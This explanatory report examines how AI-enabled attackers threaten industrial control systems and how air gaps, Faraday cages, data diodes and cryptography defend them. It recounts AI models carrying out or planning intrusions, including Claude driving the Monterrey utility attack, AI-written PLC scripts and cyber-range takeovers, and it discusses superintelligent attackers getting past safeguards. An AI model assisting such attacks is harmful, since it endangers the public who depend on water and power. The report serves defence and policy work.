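# Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attack: air gaps, Faraday cages, data-flow limits and cryptography

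## The control systems, the attackers and the four safeguards

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger many people or the economy, such as power, water, transport and hospitals. Computers run most of the machinery in these systems, so anyone who controls the computers can damage the machinery or turn it off, and human attackers have done both. AI models that find software flaws and carry out long tasks on their own now add to the danger. Some researchers also ask which defenses would hold against a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Four safeguards come up often: the air gap, which leaves a system with no network connection to the outside; the Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that weakens radio signals; limits on how much data may flow and in which direction; and cryptography.

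Governments find it hard to say which systems count as critical. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the United States has tried. A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them "would have a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Federal policy sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of it. The Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the most critical class. A country could probably pay for shielding, guards and a fully separate network at 88 sites, though a small town's water works is unlikely to be among them. It is hard to imagine anyone paying for the same protection at 77,000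 sites.

A short list also has a weakness, because infrastructures depend on one another. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Suppose a power company loses the microwave link it uses to control its transmission lines. Its operators can no longer monitor or control the grid, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a wide-area blackout. Water treatment, refineries and pipelines that nobody attacked then stop too.

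### How operational technology differs from office IT

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Problems in office IT, which handles documents, mail and payments, usually lead to lost data or business, but a wrong instruction in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve.

The age of the equipment matters a great deal for security. NIST puts the life of an office component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, so a controller bought in 2015 may still be running a pump in 2030. Many older devices have too little memory or computing power for encryption, and some lack even password protection. Known flaws also stay unfixed for longer, because a plant that runs around the clock can't install a security fix overnight and restart its machines as an office can. The plant and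 the vendor must both test the fix first, and the plant must then wait for an outage planned days or weeks ahead. Sometimes no fix exists because the vendor has stopped supporting the software.

OT also has different priorities from office IT, which puts the secrecy and correctness of data first. OT owners typically care more about correct data and keeping the system running than about secrecy. Safety overrides all of these, and NIST rules out any security measure that impairs it. A strict login procedure that is sensible in an office could be dangerous in a control room, because an operator in an emergency has to be able to reach the controls at once.

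Older OT systems had some protection because they stood alone and ran specialised software on specialised hardware. Owners have since moved to ordinary network equipment and operating systems, and have linked plants to company offices and remote staff. Steffenson points out in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, a 2026 commentary from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, that owners did this for efficiency and put off the security costs.

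### From sensor to pump

Almost all OT is built around control loops. A sensor measures a physical process, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, breaker or motor) changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment. Loops repeat every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others, mostly with no human involved.

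*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes such a loop in a water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design runs for security research. Raw water flows through a motorised valve into a tank. A sensor on the tank sends the water level to a PLC, which opens the valve when the level falls to a "low" mark and closes it at a "high" mark. The same PLC runs the pump that sends water on to the next stage, starting it when a second tank further along is low and stopping it when that tank is high. Staff monitor the process on the operator's screen, where they can also change the targets.

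Suppose an attacker replaces the first tank's level reading with a constant, normal value while the inlet valve is shut. The valve stays shut because the reported level never reaches the low mark. The second tank runs down as usual, so the PLC starts the pump, which drains the first tank. The pump then runs dry, becomes noisy, and would eventually overheat and break. The PLC executes its program correctly throughout, but with a false reading. *Attack Rules* (2021), a study of the same plant, describes the reverse case, in which the attacker holds the inlet valve open and fakes a level within the normal range. The tank overflows, and the operator's system raises no alarm because it depends on the same reading.

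Engineers can catch some of this by checking the numbers against each other. If x(k) is the water level at one moment, the level at the next moment should be

x(k+1) = x(k) + α(uᵢ(k) − uₒ(k)),

where uᵢ is the inflow, uₒ the outflow, and α converts a flow into a change of height. The detection program that Adepu and Mathur tested works out the expected level in this way, averages its distance from the reported level over a run of readings, and signals an attack when the average passes a threshold. A level that stands still while the flow meter shows water leaving the tank fails the check. If the attacker can forge the flow readings too, the check loses its value.

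A mechanical cut-off at the pump is a cruder protection that does not depend on the readings. Adepu and Mathur remark that it would prevent the damage. Hazardous plants also install a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion generally has to defeat this system as well as the control system. NIST notes that safety systems historically had an air gap between them and the rest of the plant, but that some modern ones exchange data with the control system or share a device with it. This is convenient, but it gives an intruder in the control system a possible path to the safety system.

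False readings have wrecked a site without any attacker. At Taum Sauk in Missouri, a hydroelectric plant pumped water up to a hilltop reservoir when power was cheap and released it when power was expensive. The reservoir wall gave way on December 14, 2005. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), a report for the federal energy regulator, explains the technical causes. The water-level sensors hung in plastic pipes, which the owner had not anchored to the wall because doing so would have pierced a new liner. The pipes shifted and raised the sensors, so the readings came out too low. Staff noticed in the autumn and lowered the pumps' automatic stopping point by two feet, which was not enough. On the morning of the breach, the display showed the water about four feet (1.2 metres) below its true level. When an operator at a distant control centre stopped the last pump by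 hand, at what looked like the right moment, water was already running over the lowest part of the wall.

Taum Sauk also had a backup, two probes near the top of the wall that could stop the pumps. But after a change to the program, the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet for a full minute, and the upper one sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water could spill over without reaching it. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, through a state park and a campground. An independent backup is reliable only if it is inspected regularly, whether the false reading comes from a loose pipe or an intruder.

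Attackers have since caused overflows on purpose, on a smaller scale. In Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, hackers made the water system overflow until officials shut it down and took over manually, according to The Texas Tribune's *Rural Texas towns report cyberattacks that caused one water system to overflow* (2024). The city manager said the disinfection system was unaffected and the public was never in danger. The harm was limited in large part because staff could still run the system by hand.

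### Three aims and four safeguards

An attacker may want to send commands in, take information out, or stop the service. The pump, the overflowing tank, changed alarm limits and altered PLC programs are all examples of sending commands in. False readings belong in the same group because they make the controller issue the harmful command itself.

Exfiltration, or taking information out, matters even in a water works, where the water level is hardly a secret, because an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the plant to forge a believable reading. The organisers of the Singapore contests gave the attacking teams the network layout, the protocols and the device details a month in advance, but a real attacker has to find or steal them. At a site that holds cryptographic keys or weapons designs, the stolen information is itself the main loss.

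Stopping the service can take the least skill. An attacker may only need to flood a network with traffic, jam a radio link or cut a cable, and operators who can no longer monitor their plant may have to shut it down themselves.

The four safeguards counter different aims of an attacker. An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and less trusted networks. Separating connected networks with firewalls, which engineers call segmentation, is weaker. A Faraday cage is a conducting enclosure that weakens electromagnetic signals passing in or out. Limits on data flow include data diodes, which are hardware devices that physically let data pass in only one direction, and caps on how much data a link may carry. Cryptography provides encryption, which hides a message's contents, and authentication, which proves that a command came from its stated sender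 and that nobody altered it.

| Safeguard | Sending commands in | Taking information out | Stopping the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Blocks network routes; does not block a USB stick or a technician's laptop | Blocks network routes; does not block removable media | Blocks floods of traffic from outside; no help if power fails |
| Faraday cage | Weakens radio signals only; no effect on a cable | Weakens electromagnetic leakage only | Weakens jamming and electromagnetic pulses only |
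| Data-flow limits | An outward-only diode blocks them on that link; a cap does little, as commands are short | An inward-only diode blocks it on that link; a cap slows bulk copying | An outward-only diode keeps floods off that link |
| Cryptography | Rejects forged commands while the keys stay secret | Makes copied data unreadable while the keys stay secret | Rejects a forged "off" command; little else |

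A single diode cannot serve both of the first two aims. A power plant that must publish its output would point the diode outward, so that information can leave but commands cannot come in over that link. An archive of secrets would point it inward to keep the secrets from leaving. The Faraday cage has the narrowest use of the four safeguards because most plants have cables, and the cage does not stop commands that arrive through them.

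The safeguards are weakest in the last column. Some even make it harder to keep a service running, since owners often install a link to remote pumping stations and substations so that staff can diagnose and repair faults from elsewhere, and without it someone has to drive there.

### A ladder of attackers

How much a safeguard has to withstand depends on who is attacking. Criminals with AI tools are the least capable attackers considered here. They mostly want money, so they tend to prefer easy targets and threats that victims will pay to end. Until recently they also lacked the skill for much else. Steffenson argues that AI is giving far more people capabilities that once required a state's resources and months of reconnaissance, and points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found thousands of severe flaws in widely used software. An attacker who finds a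 flaw in an operating system still has to learn which valve to open. But the gap between criminals and the next most capable attackers has narrowed, and defenders who planned only for unskilled criminals should probably revise their plans.

State attackers have money, patience and staff. They can buy the same model of PLC that the target uses and rehearse on it, tamper with equipment before delivery, or place an employee inside. State-directed attacks can also be crude and still do physical harm. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described an indictment alleging that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, founded, funded and directed a group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. The group attacked drinking-water systems in several American states, damaged their controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of water, then posted videos online boasting about its attacks.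 The security firm Mandiant had linked at least one of the 2024 attacks on Texas towns to the same group. Simple safeguards might well have prevented the harm.

On the third rung, no human directs the attack. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task through many actions of its own. Its operator, if it has one, can run many copies at once. Agents can run continuously, and the threat of prison or retaliation, which restrains criminals and governments to some degree, may not deter them. Defenders may not know at first what is attacking them. RAND, an American policy research institute, built a crisis exercise around this problem, in which participants advised the President after a large cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure,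 with no known motive.

Superintelligence is the highest level of attacker, and the only one that nobody can test defences against. A contest like the one in Singapore can show that a detector catches what skilled people try in a few hours, but engineers can learn little from it about an attacker that thinks of things people cannot. They can only reason about limits that apply to any attacker, however clever, such as the fact that a diode with no return path carries no return signal.

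Access matters separately from skill, because an insider of modest ability can do things that a highly skilled outsider cannot. Teams in the Singapore contest chose to play either a cyber-criminal, who could not touch the plant or connect engineering software directly to its PLCs, or an insider, who could do both. Outside a contest, an attacker at any skill level may gain an insider's help through bribery, threats or deception.

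The central dispute is whether any safeguard would hold against a superintelligent attacker. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that some might, because even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They expect such safeguards to make attacks harder and detection more likely, but do not promise a perfect defence. Otto Barten, founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with human extinction, replies that humans have already got past the safeguards they name. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap, and people with access can be talked into opening a Faraday cage or handing over a key. Barten sees no reason to expect that measures that failed against human attackers would, by default,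 stop a far more intelligent one.

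## What AI has added to attacks on industrial systems

By December 2026, AI models had broken into simulated industrial networks and moved real equipment in a laboratory. As far as anyone has shown, attackers outside the laboratory have achieved much less with AI. In the one case with detailed evidence, the attacker failed to reach the control equipment. The attacks that did disturb water supplies in 2026 seem to have needed little more than an exposed device and a weak password.

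### What attackers have done

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in northern Mexico. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from an attacker who had broken into several Mexican government organisations, including the utility, since December 2025. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help analyse the utility intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the files, most of them attack scripts written by AI, so the attacker's use of AI is firmly established.

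The unidentified attacker used two commercial AI services. Anthropic's Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude built from publicly known techniques and revised whenever something failed. A second program, for controlling hijacked computers from outside, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

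The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and set Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the plant and let staff monitor and control machinery through a web page. It identified the server as a valuable target within hours, although the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords, both factory defaults and ones specific to the utility. It tried them in bulk on the login page, which required a single password. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's control systems by another route.

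The utility had a narrow escape. The attacker could already move freely through the office network, and the login page that stopped the attack relied on a single password. Presumably the attacker failed to guess it because someone had replaced the default with a strong one.

Other attackers have gone after industrial equipment deliberately. On August 19, 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes attackers who search the internet for Siemens S7 controllers, a common family of PLCs, and target them with AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The targets include controllers made for safety systems. The attackers concentrated on manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

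The agencies observed these attackers getting into devices that had default passwords or barely any protection, then reading the controllers' memory and writing to it. Writing is more serious than reading because a PLC acts on the values in its memory. The agencies could not tell what the writes were for. They thought the attackers might be exploring, testing their tools or preparing for a later attack, and judged that the campaign as a whole was probably preparation. They say in the advisory that such attacks could halt production, disable safety interlocks, wreck machinery and cause failures that spread to other systems, but they describe no site where these attackers had done any of this.

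They state as fact that AI generated the scripts, but they do not explain how they know or name the attackers. They may well have evidence they cannot publish, but for now outsiders cannot check the claim.

Attackers did cause physical harm in July 2026, when they attacked American water systems. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted that month. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports at least 12 affected states and 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone. Many of the PLCs had a cellular modem for remote access and no firewall, so attackers could reach them directly from the internet. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses so that operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. In some cases they also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns,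 according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026).

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that some utilities lost water pressure and others had floods. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. At least one organisation found that someone had altered its controllers' programs at several sites. The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next.

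WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), a notice from the water industry's information-sharing body, includes organisations with mature security programmes among the targets, so poor security habits do not explain every case. It also mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. CISA nevertheless found no significant disruption, which is a fair description of the national water supply but may not fit a town with a boil-water notice.

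No one has established that AI had any part in the July attacks. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) connects them with the August advisory because the AI-generated scripts target a kind of device that was central to the water attacks. This is suggestive, but the attacks CISA describes could have been carried out without AI. Hackers made the water system in Muleshoe overflow in 2024, when AI models could do far less. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported a federal warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers who had tampered with project files and data on internet-connected industrial equipment, causing disruption and financial loss. Officials suspect Iran in the July attacks as well, but have not formally blamed it.

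The evidence is thinnest for an attack on a British power plant. The Telegraph reported in August 2026 that Iran-backed hackers had broken into the plant and that it then shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. Sabin, who relays the report, says the type of plant and the devices involved are unknown. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group carried out the British and American attacks. Sabin gives no evidence that the hackers used AI on the plant.

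### What tests show

Researchers who run a test know what the AI did, which is seldom true of an incident, but they also decide how hard its task will be. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on an industrial system, and a model has to get through both office IT and OT to complete it.

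In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the result reveals little about its skill with OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human about 20 hours.

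These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They were small, the model started with access to them, and nobody was defending them. Setting off alarms also had no consequences for the model, though at a real plant it might have ended the attack. But AISI capped the amount of text that a model could process in each attempt, and found that results were still improving when the models reached the cap. The three-in-ten figure may therefore be too high for a real plant, although the model might do better if it were allowed to process more text.

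AISI has since built a harder range, though it simulates a company's office network and has no industrial equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models took over this network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

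AISI lists many caveats. It had turned off the models' safeguards, so a customer using the public versions should get less help. The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The designers had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without doing so.

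Even with these caveats, the result matters for industrial systems. The IT systems in Cooling Tower stopped the first version of Mythos Preview, and the Monterrey attacker went through the utility's office network to look for a way into the plant. If a model can take over a well-secured office network, the plant's security depends more on the barrier between the two.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, has tested AI models at that barrier and beyond it, using unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved equipment within minutes. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells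 security services and so gains from alarming results. A laboratory is also tidier than a plant that engineers have been extending for 20 years. Such a plant has more oddities to confuse an intruder, but probably also more forgotten connections that an intruder could use.

AI did far worse at breaking into a PLC's own software. On September 1, 2026, the security company Forescout published a test on a PLC made by WAGO. Its researchers had an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to take control of a device) for a similar WAGO model with the same flaw, and they asked Claude to adapt it. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. A researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends and help it understand the device's software. After they had solved the main problem together, Claude produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. While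 trying to turn the attack into lasting remote control, it then wrote to the wrong part of the memory and permanently disabled the PLC.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and left the PLC intact. Daniel dos Santos, who leads its research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude had needed help with both what to exploit and how. But the test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were no longer the strongest models when the results came out. An attacker who disables a controller by accident may also still force a plant to stop.

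The test involved the same type of device as the July attacks on water utilities but had little else in common with them. Those attackers seem not to have needed such an exploit, because they could reach the controllers directly and often found weak or default passwords. Forescout notes that attackers have usually preferred to manipulate PLCs through the ordinary channels that engineers use.

The largest set of tests, from the security company Frenos, measured only planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to put together a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. Frenos gave the models an objective and information about possible targets, and they had to work out the steps. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier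 succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%, less often than the best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download), at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

Frenos has not named the models, which makes the wide spread in their results hard to explain. The weaker three may have refused some of the requests, or "frontier" may be a loose label. Frenos also sells security products to the industries it is warning. Its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks the figures understate the danger, because the researchers guided the models with a fairly simple setup. But a plan that looks right can still fail on the equipment. Forescout's researchers lost a PLC on their own bench even though they knew exactly what they wanted from it.

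### Faster attacks or new ones

Security experts told Sabin in August that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but has not fundamentally changed how they get into industrial systems. Mueller pointed out that an attacker who might once have had to buy a PLC or study its manuals can now ask a model. Dragos reached much the same conclusion after Monterrey. It found that the attacker had used known techniques very quickly, with no new ability to attack OT, and that a model had drawn the attacker's attention to OT in the first place.

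The known incidents fit this view, since exposed modems, default passwords and links between office and plant networks all predate the AI models. In principle that is good news, because owners know how to fix these weaknesses. CISA advises them to remove remote access they do not need and to route the rest through one secure gateway instead of directly to a PLC.

But the fixes have come slowly. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, but dropped the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. On August 31, 2026, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, in which private experts help water utilities secure their equipment. Until such efforts reach most small utilities, attackers who can exploit only old weaknesses will still find many of them.

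The August advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA goes further than the experts. It warns that AI lets attackers quickly add new methods of attack and "adapt to defensive measures". It describes attackers using AI to rewrite their tools, and does not claim that the scripts change by themselves inside a plant. It gives no example of an attacker getting past a particular defence this way.

Other cases provide better evidence of adaptation. When Claude's tools failed in Monterrey, it repaired and improved them within hours. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks on a model water-treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes one run in which the tool for getting round a Windows security feature failed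 and Claude switched to a different known method. The laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. Blocking one known method therefore delays an attacker less than it used to, although the attacker is still choosing from known methods that defenders can also study.

Zero Energy is less consistent with the idea that AI adds only speed. Its designers had planted no weakness for the models to find, so the models did their own security research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built tools and, according to Zorz, devised new techniques. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Nobody has published a comparable result for OT, and Forescout's trouble with a single PLC suggests that the devices themselves were still difficult for the models of early 2026.

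That difficulty may not last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. It would be unwise to design a plant due to run until 2040 on the assumption that AI will only use today's techniques.

When choosing safeguards, it matters whether a defence removes a route of attack or only makes it slower and more awkward to use. An unusual controller, an undocumented network or a flaw too tedious to be worth exploiting used to offer some protection, because an attack would have taken a specialist weeks. AI is weakening that protection, and Forescout now advises owners not to dismiss a flaw because it looks hard to exploit. By contrast, the July attackers could not have logged in remotely to a PLC with no connection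 to any outside network, however good their scripts were.

Defenders may also have less time to react. The sixteen minutes in Booz Allen's test is a short time for a small utility with no security staff on duty at night. Dragos argues that plants still need firewalls, patches and strong passwords, but also need to monitor their networks for intruders. Dragos sells such monitoring, but its argument is reasonable.

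It is unclear how well monitoring would work against an AI attacker. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts, but Forescout expects AI-generated exploits to cause repeated crashes that an attentive operator could notice. AISI's ranges have not settled the question. In April AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy, its hardest range as of December, still had nobody to respond to an alarm.

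## Air gaps: what counts as isolation and how often it exists

Plant owners often believe they have an air gap when they don't. Some have forgotten a connection or never knew about it. Others use the term loosely, for plants still connected to other networks by cable or radio.

In the strict sense, two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data moves between them "only manually, under human control". AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, quotes this definition from a 2015 US government glossary and an internet standards document. The second condition rules out wireless links, which need no cable but carry data automatically.

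### Arrangements that fall short of a gap

Commercial usage is looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps", in which two systems share a network and only encryption or user permissions separate them. Under the strict definition this is segmentation, because both systems' traffic runs through the same equipment. Anyone who gains control of that equipment may be able to remove the barrier.

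Virtual networks have the same weakness. A network switch can label traffic and keep the labelled groups apart, so one switch can replace several. This is cheap, and almost all network equipment can do it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), a government agency, rates these software divisions as "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from everything else, and accepts them only as a temporary measure while the owner builds something better.

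If an owner wants engineers or a vendor to log in remotely, the firewall has to let them through, and an attacker with a stolen password can get in the same way. The water utility in Monterrey protected this kind of access with a single password.

Some plants normally stay connected but can disconnect in a crisis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says such a plant needs both physical separation and isolation. Physical separation means that its vital systems share no working equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with any other network. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep running. A plant with its own switches and routers could still be unable to run alone if, for example, its operators' logins depend on a server at head office. Even a plant that meets both requirements has no air gap until someone disconnects it.

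### Four hard cases

A vendor's modem ends an air gap even if nobody at the plant knows the modem is there. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed equipment, repeats a CISA warning in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) that operators, vendors and contractors install cellular modems that may not appear in records or routine scans. Such a modem doesn't connect to the office network, so an engineer who checked only the links between office and plant would miss it. A modem that staff switch on only for service visits still breaks the gap while it is on.

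Whether a maintenance laptop breaks an air gap depends on what else it is connected to at the time. If a technician plugs it into a PLC while it is also online through a phone, the laptop joins the two networks and there is no gap. If the technician goes online at the office, disconnects, and later plugs the laptop in at the plant, the gap formally survives because a person has carried the data across, but malicious software picked up at the office can still reach the PLC.

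Shared power management is harder to classify. Control rooms have battery units to carry them through a power cut, and software that shuts the computers down safely when the battery runs low. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) describes an open-source program in which computers trust a master computer's reports about the battery, so an attacker posing as the master could make them shut down. Control computers that receive such reports over a network shared with the office are not air-gapped. If the office network can switch off the battery unit but cannot send data to the control computers, the arrangement arguably meets the strict definition, but an intruder in the office network may still be able to stop the plant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre closes this loophole by requiring that less critical networks have no control over the batteries and generators.

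A system can be air-gapped even if staff transfer data by USB stick every week, because the definition expressly allows people to carry data by hand. It would not be air-gapped if a program sent the same file over a cable on the same schedule. An attacker could use the cable at any hour, but the stick only once a week, and staff would have an opportunity to inspect the stick. They may not inspect it well, and malware such as Stuxnet has crossed real air gaps.

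### How often the gap is missing

In January 2003, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio thought that a firewall protected their network, according to OODA Loop (2003). On January 25, the Slammer worm, which copied itself through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, infected that network. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) describes how it got in. The firewall at FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a leased data line that entered the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, then spread over that line into the corporate network and from there into the plant network.

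The worm spread by sending 376-byte copies of itself to random addresses, not by targeting nuclear plants. It sent so many that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. The display that gathers the main safety readings was unavailable to operators for 4 hours 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor, and an analogue backup for the display kept working. The reactor also held no fuel, having been out of service since workers found a hole in its head in February 2002. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, warned the regulator that future worms would not attack only defueled plants.

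In February 2002, almost a year earlier, the regulator had warned plant owners about connections that bypass their defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the warning but did not tell the plant's computer engineers. The engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before the worm appeared.

Davis-Besse had no air gap when the worm reached it. FirstEnergy had connected the plant network to its corporate network, and the consultant's line bypassed the only firewall between those networks and the outside. Afterwards, the company began documenting every external connection and added a second firewall, between the plant and corporate networks, but the regulator's list of its corrective actions does not include disconnecting the two.

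Links between plant and office networks seem to have been normal in that period. In May 2011, Seán McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that, in hundreds of assessments at private companies, assessors had never found the operations network separate from the business network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250. FedScoop later quoted McGurk as saying that, in more than 500 assessments, he had always been told that the networks were not connected, and that this had always been wrong.

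McGurk's record is strong evidence that owners are poor judges of how isolated their plants are, but weaker evidence about how many plants have a real air gap. Companies volunteered for the department's assessments, some after an intrusion, and an owner who guarded a gap carefully may have had less reason to ask for help. A direct connection may also run through a firewall, so we can't tell from the figure of 11 how many of these plants an outsider could have entered.

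Later surveys suggest that connections have become more common. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) cites a survey by the security company Fortinet in which 54% of businesses had set up remote access to OT by 2024, up from 40% in 2022. Equipment that staff can reach remotely is not air-gapped, so more than half of these businesses lacked an air gap for at least part of their OT. In 2025, SANS, which trains security staff, found that half of the incidents reported in its survey had begun with unauthorised access from outside. Many companies had set up remote access hurriedly during the pandemic in 2020 and never made it more secure. Fewer than 15% had stronger controls such as recording each session or approving it in real time.

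Internet scans measure the most extreme failure, which is industrial equipment that answers anyone who contacts it.

| Scan | Period | Exposed systems | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Early 2026 | About 134,000 | Up about 4% from 2024 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | About 180,000 addresses a month | Roughly flat |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published 2025 | 68,243 | Single count |

The totals differ partly because the researchers searched for different industrial protocols and counted in different ways. Many devices change their internet address often, so a monthly count of addresses can include the same device several times. Some systems are decoys that security researchers put online to study attackers. Others are real but unimportant. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* shows an operator's screen full of valves, pumps and temperatures that turned out to belong to a brewery.

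On the other hand, scans miss every plant that an attacker could reach only through its office network. The plants in McGurk's assessments could have had their 11 connections without appearing in any of these counts. Nobody knows how many industrial devices exist, so the scans can't be used to calculate what percentage of plants have an air gap. They do show that well over 100,000 internet addresses lead straight to industrial equipment or something imitating it, and that years of official warnings have not brought the number down.

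The owners of exposed industrial systems are hard to find. About 70% of the systems that Censys counted are on consumer or mobile networks, often at pump houses, well sites and substations where a cellular link may be the only option. Public records for these IP addresses name the phone company, which doesn't control the equipment. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a single carrier, Verizon, hosts 10% of the exposed industrial systems and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens. More than 80% of the systems also run an ordinary IT service such as a web page, so an intruder may not need to understand industrial protocols.

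### Planning to disconnect in a crisis

Most owners are unlikely to disconnect permanently, so governments have begun asking them to prepare for temporary isolation. On July 28, 2026, US and Australian agencies and their international partners published *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*. The guide is part of a wider US initiative. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the scenario the initiative starts from, in which owners can't trust their phone companies, internet providers or vendors, attackers are already inside the OT network, and the plant may have to run in isolation for weeks or months.

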